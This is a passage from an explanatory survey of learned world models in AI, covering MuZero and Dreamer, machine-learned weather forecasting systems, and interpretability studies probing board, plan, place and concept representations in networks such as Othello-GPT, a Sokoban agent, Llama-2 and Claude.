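plus a small penalty on large weights. The target for the reward is the reward that actually followed. The target for the value comes from the later course of the game, and the target for the policy is the distribution of visits from the search. No term compares a hidden state with the real next position, so the numbers need not correspond to pieces on squares. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

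MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the search time in Go, which tests the learned model more directly because a longer search relies on more predictions from $g$. MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but with up to ten seconds per move it still matched a search that used the true rules.

The same method worked on 57 Atari video games, where the program sees only the screen. Researchers score these games relative to a human tester, whose result counts as 100 percent. MuZero's median score was 2,041 percent, against 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier program, which had no model to search. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 games. A variant with much less experience, 200 million frames per game, reached 731 percent, against 431 percent for the best comparable program without a model.

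According to the abstract, MuZero does this "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of its search but could mislead readers about the whole system. People still gave MuZero the list of possible actions, the legal moves at the actual board position, and the reward, which in board games is +1, 0 or −1 at the end. MuZero also trained on real games, in which human-written software applied the rules to every move. It had to infer the rules from that software's behavior instead of running the software during its search.

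### Models that predict only what matters for a decision

MuZero's kind of model has a precise definition. Suppose $V$ assigns a number to each state for how good it is, and a policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The *Bellman operator* for a model $P$ gives the expected reward at the next step plus the expected goodness of the state after it, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$:

$$(T_P^{\pi}V)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

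*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls two models *value-equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions if this formula gives the same answer under both models for every state and every policy and value function in those sets. A model can therefore be wrong about what will happen and still be value-equivalent to the true model.

For example, suppose a push opens the sticking door with probability 0.8, but only halfway in half of those cases. The robot fits through either way, so both outcomes have the same value. A learned model that predicts a wide-open door after every successful push will be wrong about what the camera shows after half of those pushes, but any plan based on it for getting through will be as good as one based on the truth. If the robot must instead carry a table that needs the full width, the real chance that one push makes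 enough room is 0.4, but the model still gives 0.8.

The theorems about agents with many goals don't rule this out, because MuZero has one goal per game. Its training doesn't guarantee that its model would help with a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible.

MuZero doesn't fully achieve value equivalence even for its own goal. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with those the real environment gave. The predictions were nearly perfect over one or two steps, but the errors grew with every further step, even for actions the agent itself would choose. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely an agent was to choose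 a sequence, the worse its model predicted the outcome.

This limits how much an agent can discover by planning. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave badly wrong estimates of how well the better policies that the same agents learned later would perform. An agent searching in such a model could consider an excellent plan without recognizing that it was good. This is a milder version of a problem that Schmidhuber foresaw in 1990 for controllers that stop exploring.

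He and colleagues also removed the two networks that normally guide the search, so that it depended on the model alone. In the pole task, it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. In the spacecraft task and Breakout, it failed completely. They conclude that the move probabilities not only save time but also keep the search where the model is accurate, by steering it toward familiar actions.

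That leaves the question of how a model with growing errors could match perfect rules at Go. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained smaller versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. On a small Go board, the pictures stayed sharp for several moves ahead and blurred by about 20. In Atari games, the ball, the ghosts and the score blurred sooner. (Some of the blur may be the decoder's fault, since it often missed moving objects even in the current frame.)

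A search tree from Gomoku, a game won by the first player to line up five stones, illustrates value equivalence. The search continued after Black had won, and White completed a row of five as well. This position can't occur in a real game, and the decoded board was blurry, but the model still correctly valued it as a win for Black. In a larger sample, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

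Guei and colleagues found that averaging explains much of the rest. The search judges a move by the mean of many values, and in Go the individual errors fell on both sides of the truth and partly canceled. Silver and colleagues had suggested this in 2017 as an advantage over conventional chess search, which can carry the single largest error to the top of the tree. Averaging made almost no difference in Pong, where the model's errors consistently pointed the same way and so couldn't cancel.

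A bigger search can only partly compensate for errors in a learned model. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. More search should not hurt performance in this way when the model is perfect. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) similarly found that planning with MuZero's model could make up for small differences between the training environment and a new one, but could not by itself produce strong performance in unfamiliar variations.

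MuZero's match results are good evidence that its learned model works in the Go positions that strong players reach, but not that the model would give the right answer about an arbitrary position, as the supplied rules do.

### Dreamer practices inside its own model

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer programs use the learned model mainly as a place to practice, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment. Unlike MuZero's model, it learns to reproduce what the agent observes as well as the rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested how much each kind of learning contributes to DreamerV3, the third version, by switching them off in turn. The program depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations.

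DreamerV3's best-known result is in *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. Getting a diamond requires a long chain of tasks and takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first program to get one from scratch, without recordings of human play. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. Several strong competing programs got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

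Those agents learned by playing the actual game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learns only from recordings, in three phases.

1. A network compresses each video frame, and a second network learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Only a small part of the video needs to come with a record of the actions.
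2. The second network also learns to imitate the recorded players on specific tasks and to predict the rewards attached to the recordings.
3. The agent practices inside the model. It starts from a recorded situation, the model generates what follows, and the reward predictor scores the result.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game during training, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. Its learned model of the game needs four passes through the network per frame, compared with 64 or more for typical models of this kind, so it can run in real time on one graphics processor.

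Hafner and colleagues protect against a bad model in several ways. They add slight noise to the model's past frames so that its own small mistakes disrupt it less. They also keep information about the current task out of the frame predictions. Otherwise, the model could learn that players who set out to find diamonds tend to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the agent does. During practice, a penalty keeps the agent's behavior close to the recorded players', which should also keep it near situations in the model's training data. The move probabilities in MuZero have a similar effect.

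People supplied the recordings, the tasks, the rewards and the controls. As in the *Doom* experiment, the rules came indirectly from the game's code. The practical argument for the method comes from robotics, where no such code exists and practice with a half-trained machine can be dangerous. But a robot has to succeed nearly every time, which is a higher standard than being first to get a diamond.

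### Forecasting weather from equations and from past weather

Weather forecasting is in one respect easier for a learned model than game playing, because the atmosphere doesn't react to the forecast and no planner uses the model to search for promising actions, so nothing steers the model toward situations it predicts badly.

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and assigns each one values such as temperature, wind and humidity. Equations for the motion of air and heat then give the values a few minutes later, and a supercomputer repeats the calculation until the forecast covers the coming days. People also have to write approximations for processes smaller than a box, such as cloud formation. The best-known system of this kind is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which uses boxes about 9 kilometers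 wide.

A learned forecast starts from the same kind of grid but uses no equations of motion. A neural network trained on decades of past weather predicts the atmosphere's state, typically six hours ahead, and then takes its own output as the next input. Google DeepMind's GraphCast works this way and gives a single forecast. DeepMind's GenCast produces an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts that shows the range of what might happen. *Beyond the record* (2026) includes both among the learned models that have, within a few years, come to rival or beat the IFS on standard tests.

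Weather agencies now run such models every day. ECMWF runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs AI counterparts to its physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) and the ensemble version, GEFS.

| System | Forecasts per run | Operational since | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | 1 | February 25, 2025 | better than the single IFS forecast on most variables |
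| AIFS ENS | 51 | July 1, 2025 | better than the IFS ensemble on most variables |
| AIGFS | 1 | December 2025 | comparable to the GFS |
| AIGEFS | 31 | December 2025 | 18 to 24 more hours of skill than GEFS |
| HGEFS | 62 | December 2025 | better than GEFS or AIGEFS alone |

The European results come from ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*. The American results come from NOAA's announcement, which insideHPC carried as *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). With an extra 18 to 24 hours of skill, a forecast for next Sunday is about as good as the old system's forecast for Saturday. NOAA described its figures as early results, and both agencies were evaluating their own systems.

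Learned models have since begun to predict more variables. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reported that an upgrade of the IFS, ECMWF's physical model, was scheduled for May 2026. The upgrade went live together with a second version of AIFS, ECMWF's learned model. According to ECMWF, the new AIFS predicts ocean waves several days ahead substantially better than the upgraded IFS does, and it also predicts snow cover better.

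The AI models need far less computing to produce a forecast than the physics-based ones. According to NOAA figures reported by TechSpot, a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3 percent of the computing that the GFS needs. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the AI ensemble needs 9 percent of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. These figures leave out training, which takes a lot of energy but isn't repeated for each forecast.

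### The physics that learned forecasts still depend on

AIFS contains no equations of motion, but it depends on a system that contains them. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere only at some places and times. To get a complete picture, called an *analysis*, a weather center runs its physics model for a few hours and corrects the result to fit the measurements. ECMWF has also produced analyses for past decades in this way, and the resulting dataset, ERA5, is the standard training material for learned weather models.

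*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges that learned models mostly depend on ERA5 and on analyses from the IFS, both for training and for making forecasts. ECMWF says it trained the current AIFS ensemble on ERA5 data for 1979–2022 and then on its own operational analyses for 2018–2024. The ensemble also needs a new analysis to start each forecast, so if ECMWF switched off the IFS, AIFS would have no starting point until someone built a replacement.

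NOAA's AIGFS depends on people in a similar way. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, call it an "emulator" of the GFS, which they made by further training a Google DeepMind model. People also chose the ontology in all these systems. The networks predict temperature, wind and humidity on a grid because meteorologists had already decided that these quantities describe the weather. The learned model has replaced the physics-based transition function, but estimating the present state still relies on physics.

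Some designs also use human-supplied physics in the forecast itself. The 2025 update to AIFS added physical constraints on the network's output, and precipitation forecasts improved substantially. Google's NeuralGCM uses much more supplied physics. It solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, where human-written approximations are weakest.

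NOAA's HGEFS combines the two approaches at the end by pooling 31 physics-based forecasts with 31 learned ones. That it beats either set alone suggests that the physics model still contributes something the learned model lacks, though part of the gain comes from size. A standard score for ensembles, the *continuous ranked probability score*, is

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

where $y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are random picks from the ensemble, and lower is better. The score penalizes distance from the truth but gives credit for honest spread. For a well-calibrated ensemble of $M$ forecasts, its expected value is proportional to $1+1/M$, so going from 31 to 62 members improves it by about 1.6 percent even if the new members come from the same model. An improvement much larger than that would have to come from combining different models.

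### Heat and wind beyond the record

One worry about a model trained on past weather is that it will fail in unprecedented conditions. *Beyond the record* points out that the equations of motion apply equally to record-breaking weather, whereas a learned model has been trained on only a few decades of data. Early studies seemed to confirm the worry, finding that learned models underestimated record-breaking events more than physics-based models did.

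Those studies tested models that give a single forecast, and some of the problem may come from how these models are trained. Suppose the current weather leads to a high of 30 °C nine times in ten and 40 °C one time in ten, and the local record is 38 °C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 31 °C, so a network trained to minimize that error will never forecast a record here, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A physics-based model produces one realistic day at a time, and some of those days will reach 40 °C. An ensemble avoids the problem by giving a new record a 10 percent chance.

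Newer tests, which use learned ensembles, had the opposite result. *Beyond the record* found that learned ensembles beat leading physics-based systems for most variables and most forecast lengths, including on values beyond the local record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that two learned ensembles also beat the IFS ensemble for heat over land, even after the researchers statistically corrected the IFS forecasts as weather services usually do. The margin was largest for the most extreme heat.

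The ranking of learned and physics-based models can depend on the data used to check their forecasts. In the heat study, learned models trained on ECMWF's operational analyses beat the IFS when checked against those analyses, but not always at the highest temperatures when checked against ERA5. Both datasets come from a physics model, and a network tends to reproduce the biases of the dataset it trained on. Weather stations provide a more independent check, and against their readings the learned models clearly beat the IFS, including on record temperatures.

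*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines why studies disagree by holding everything else fixed. It compares three learned models that give single forecasts (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with ECMWF's physics-based model on 708 starting times in 2022, a year none of the three had trained on. It defines a record as a value beyond anything at the same place in the same calendar month of 1979–2017. This makes records common enough to count, but many are less unusual than the word suggests, since a record high for March is often an ordinary temperature for July.

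The same is true across places. A temperature that breaks every record in Scotland is normal in Spain, and the training data for a global network includes thousands of such days. Beating physics-based models on local records therefore shows that a learned model can apply what it learned in one region or season to another. Forecasting weather with no close precedent anywhere is a harder test, and according to the heat study, its results don't rule out failures there.

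## What researchers find inside trained networks

MuZero, Dreamer and the weather models each have a component built to predict what happens next, but many capable networks don't. The theorems about agents with many goals suggest that these networks may still encode information about their environment, and an observer can sometimes recover that information from an agent's choices alone. But recovering it doesn't show whether the network uses it when acting, so researchers examine the network's internal activity.

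### Reading a fact, then changing it

As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A probe is a small predictor that estimates some fact from these numbers. To build one for the robot at the sticking door, researchers could record the reward-trained policy's activations at thousands of moments, label each moment "open" or "closed", and fit the probe to the labels. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, scores each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results. With activations $x$ and weights $w$, the scores are

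$$w_{\text{open}}\cdot x \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{closed}}\cdot x$$

and the probe picks the answer with the higher score. Researchers then check it on moments that were not in its training data.

High accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network has. The robot's camera image already shows the door, so if the activations preserve enough of that image, a powerful probe can learn to recognize an open door even if the network never does. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by training a similar probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence about the trained network.

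Even a fair success shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations while the network is running, for example by adding a multiple of the "open" weights:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{open}}$$

If changing the activity that a probe reads makes the robot try to drive through a closed door, the policy was relying on that activity. If the robot's behavior doesn't change, the probe may have picked up a by-product that the policy doesn't use.

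### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games suit this method because researchers know the true position after every move. In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on written lists of chess moves. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy and seemed to track the board, but they did not examine how it represented the position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined that question for the simpler game of Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

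Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which color is on a square. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of square names. They gave it no board and no rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. They also tried removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorized games can't explain the result.

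Linear probes trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. A more powerful probe, itself a small neural network, cut the error rate to 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25 percent of the time on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the probe's own abilities can't explain the much lower error rate on the trained network.

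Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, which is hard to explain unless the network computes its moves from something like a board.

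Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Their own probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Type of probe | Possible answers for each square | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
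| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc's color depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the right color in every case. A linear probe that recognized every empty square, about half of the total, and guessed the color of each disc would score about 75 percent. When the probe classified discs by owner instead of color, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding the probe's weights to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

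The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to detect the wrong categories. A probe can detect only the categories it was trained to detect, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of, and some systems may use concepts that people lack.

The finding holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned similar features of the board, and that a test matching these features to the board without labeled examples reached up to 99 percent accuracy.

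### One procedure or many rules of thumb

Researchers later examined Othello-GPT's internals, and their best guess is that it works out a position by adding up many local rules, each of which is usually right. They found evidence that it doesn't use the method a person would, which is to start from the opening board and apply the same flipping rule after every move. One rule they found works roughly like this: if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When this is wrong, later layers usually correct it.

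The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. In Othello, 1,036 local arrangements of discs can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the layers detect about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it had the whole board right. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to predict the legal moves. But when the board representation was changed in these positions, the predictions changed to match, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network therefore seems to use both the board representation and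 shortcuts.

How much this counts against a world model depends partly on what one expects an algorithm to look like inside a network. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also makes a long series of local checks when it runs. If a computer made them all at once, an observer might see no common procedure, even though a few lines of code generated them. Othello-GPT also can't use the obvious method of updating the board one move at a time. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, and it can't feed a finished board from one move back into its calculation of the next. Many partly reliable rules may be close to the best that such a network can do. Its roughly 25 million adjustable numbers also leave room for a great many rules, and a smaller network might have to learn something more compact.

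These replies are persuasive about the method of calculation. A network that works out the board from rules of thumb still represents the board, and the interventions show that it uses this representation. But such a network can fail in unusual positions where several rules go wrong together. Othello-GPT picks an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, while a correct program of a few dozen lines would never pick one. Probing the board can't establish whether a network has recovered the rules behind its data, and researchers have tested that with other tasks, such as taxi routes and orbits.

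### From the present position to future moves

A world model has to predict how states change, and a board position is only one state. Othello-GPT does encode a little about change. Nanda and colleagues could read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped, and altering that information altered its predictions. But those flips had already happened, so encoding them is not the same as predicting the next change. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) calls networks that encode game positions or map coordinates "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

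Some networks represent the future. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a deep neural network. They found that the network represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of the current move depends heavily on those representations.

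The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that learned the game purely from reward. It had no separate learned model and no planner. Its network had three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid, and the agent ran through them three times before each move.

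Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". The correct answers depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could label each moment only after seeing the rest of the game. A probe for one square had just 160 adjustable numbers, yet it did far better than a similar probe that received the visible board instead of the network's activations.

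The answers form paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. Several paths grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, the paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

They also changed the agent's plans. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they added the "never" weights along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The last column shows the range of results across the three layers with random weights of similar size.

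| Plan that they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide what it does. The interventions are strong evidence that the plans guide the agent. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since most of it is examples in which a bad plan gives way to a better one. The representations also became clear at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to think, as one would expect if it uses them to search.

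This result partly answers a question left open by Richens and colleagues' theorem, because it shows that an agent without a built-in model can use predictions to plan. It doesn't show that the agent has a complete transition function, since the probes reveal where the boxes will go under the agent's own plan, but not necessarily what would happen after a push it doesn't intend to make. The network also suits Sokoban unusually well, because its activations form a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a differently designed Sokoban agent and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

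### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent are small networks that each handle one game. Leela is much stronger but handles only chess. A large language model trains on text about almost everything, so researchers have no single, complete board to compare its activations with.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama-2 language models contain a literal map. They fed the models names of places, people, works and events, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the models' activations. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

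| Names in the dataset | Number of names | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

A linear probe could supply much of the geometry itself, even though it is too weak to store the location of Paris. Suppose the language model recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every place at the center of its country. The result would look like a rough world map, although the language model had no map.

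To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right spot. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude.

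Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track place or time. Holding one time neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. The model therefore uses some of this information, but a map of where things are doesn't predict what will happen to them. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that such maps are not a "dynamic causal world model", though they conjecture that the maps are part of one.

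### Swapping concepts inside Claude

Llama-2 is now several generations old. More recent evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who examined the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These large commercial systems are far closer to the frontier than anything else in this section, although Anthropic had already built a newer Opus by the time of the paper.

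Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, doesn't require a researcher to choose a fact and label examples of it. It finds, for every entry in the model's vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. To do this, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the activations at the final layer, and average the effect over a thousand varied prompts:

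$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change in the text, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use. The averaging filters out effects specific to a single prompt.

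Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54 percent of the time in Haiku and 70 percent in Sonnet and Opus.

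Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A single stored fact can also be used in several calculations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. One would expect this of a model whose parts other processes can use, much as changing the 0.8 in the engineer's door table changes every plan that depends on it. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

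The lens also detected plans. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned last word affected the word before it.

Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's systems, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. However, *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

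These experiments are good evidence that a large language model can combine stored facts and plan a few words ahead. They provide less evidence about whether it can predict an environment, because the number of legs on a spider and the capital of France are fixed facts, and a rhyme is part of the model's own output. Changing the robot's 0.8 would change its estimate of what an action will do, but none of the swaps in these experiments changes an estimate of that kind.

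The lens also misses information that the model uses. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, even though no line lengths appeared in the lens. When they instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines, so Claude must have been tracking their length in some form the lens did not show.

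## Tests of whether AI systems recover the rules behind their data

Probes and interventions can show that a network stores the position on a board or the location of a city. To test whether a network has also learned the rules that produced its data, researchers train it until it predicts well, then give it a task that the data didn't cover and that takes more than good prediction. Examples include getting around a closed street and working out the force on a planet. Some networks have failed these tests badly, although studies from 2026 trace several of the failures to causes other than not having learned the rules.

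### Taxi directions and the map behind them

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from lists of turns. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, northeast, east", and each network learned to predict the next turn. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three had the same general design as GPT-2, an early language model.

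The networks did very well by the usual standards. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90 percent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal next moves is weak evidence that a system has recovered a game's rules, using a variant of Connect Four as an example. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Differences between two positions may also affect which moves are legal only many moves later.

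They therefore compared longer continuations. They counted a continuation as acceptable if the network gave every step a probability above 0.01, and defined two measures.

- *Sequence compression* compares two histories that lead to the same state, which here means the same intersection and the same destination. Whatever is legal after one history is legal after the other. A pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if it accepts some continuation after only one of them.
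- *Sequence distinction* compares histories that lead to different states, so that some continuations are legal after only one of them. *Recall* is the share of these differences that the network gets right. *Precision* is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

The sticking door shows why compression matters. A robot that has opened the door and closed it again faces the same closed door as a robot that has done nothing. If a network predicts different things for the two robots, its predictions depend on something other than the state of the door.

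Vafa and colleagues also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. They then checked whether the network still completed a legal route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Success with 1% detours | Success with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
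| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

Without detours, all three networks succeeded at least 96 percent of the time. The two trained on efficient routes failed after very few detours. The network trained on random walks did far better and distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it still treated identical states as different about half the time.

The researchers then drew the map that this network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. The map had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and many streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. For comparison, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

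The results for Othello were similar. A network trained on championship games did poorly on both measures, while one trained on random games did well. Efficient drivers and expert players encounter only a small share of the situations the rules allow, which may be why a network learns less about the rules from their records.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 0.21. The models tested are now several generations old.

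### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, at least 90 percent of the time, when the taxi was there.

They also showed that the network uses this information. In one test, they edited the activations to change the taxi's represented position from one intersection to another, where both were one move from the destination. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they inserted random intersections. In another test, they inserted an intersection, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent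 of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. This is evidence of a transition function, since the test concerns where a move takes the taxi and not only where the taxi is.

The failures came from errors in how the network tracked the taxi's position. The network represents over 4,500 intersections in a space where 244 dimensions hold most of the variation, so the representations overlap. The signal for the current position gets weaker when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the test used to draw the map. When the signal is weak, the representation of a wrong intersection can become more active than that of the right one, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with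 the same legal turns have similar representations.

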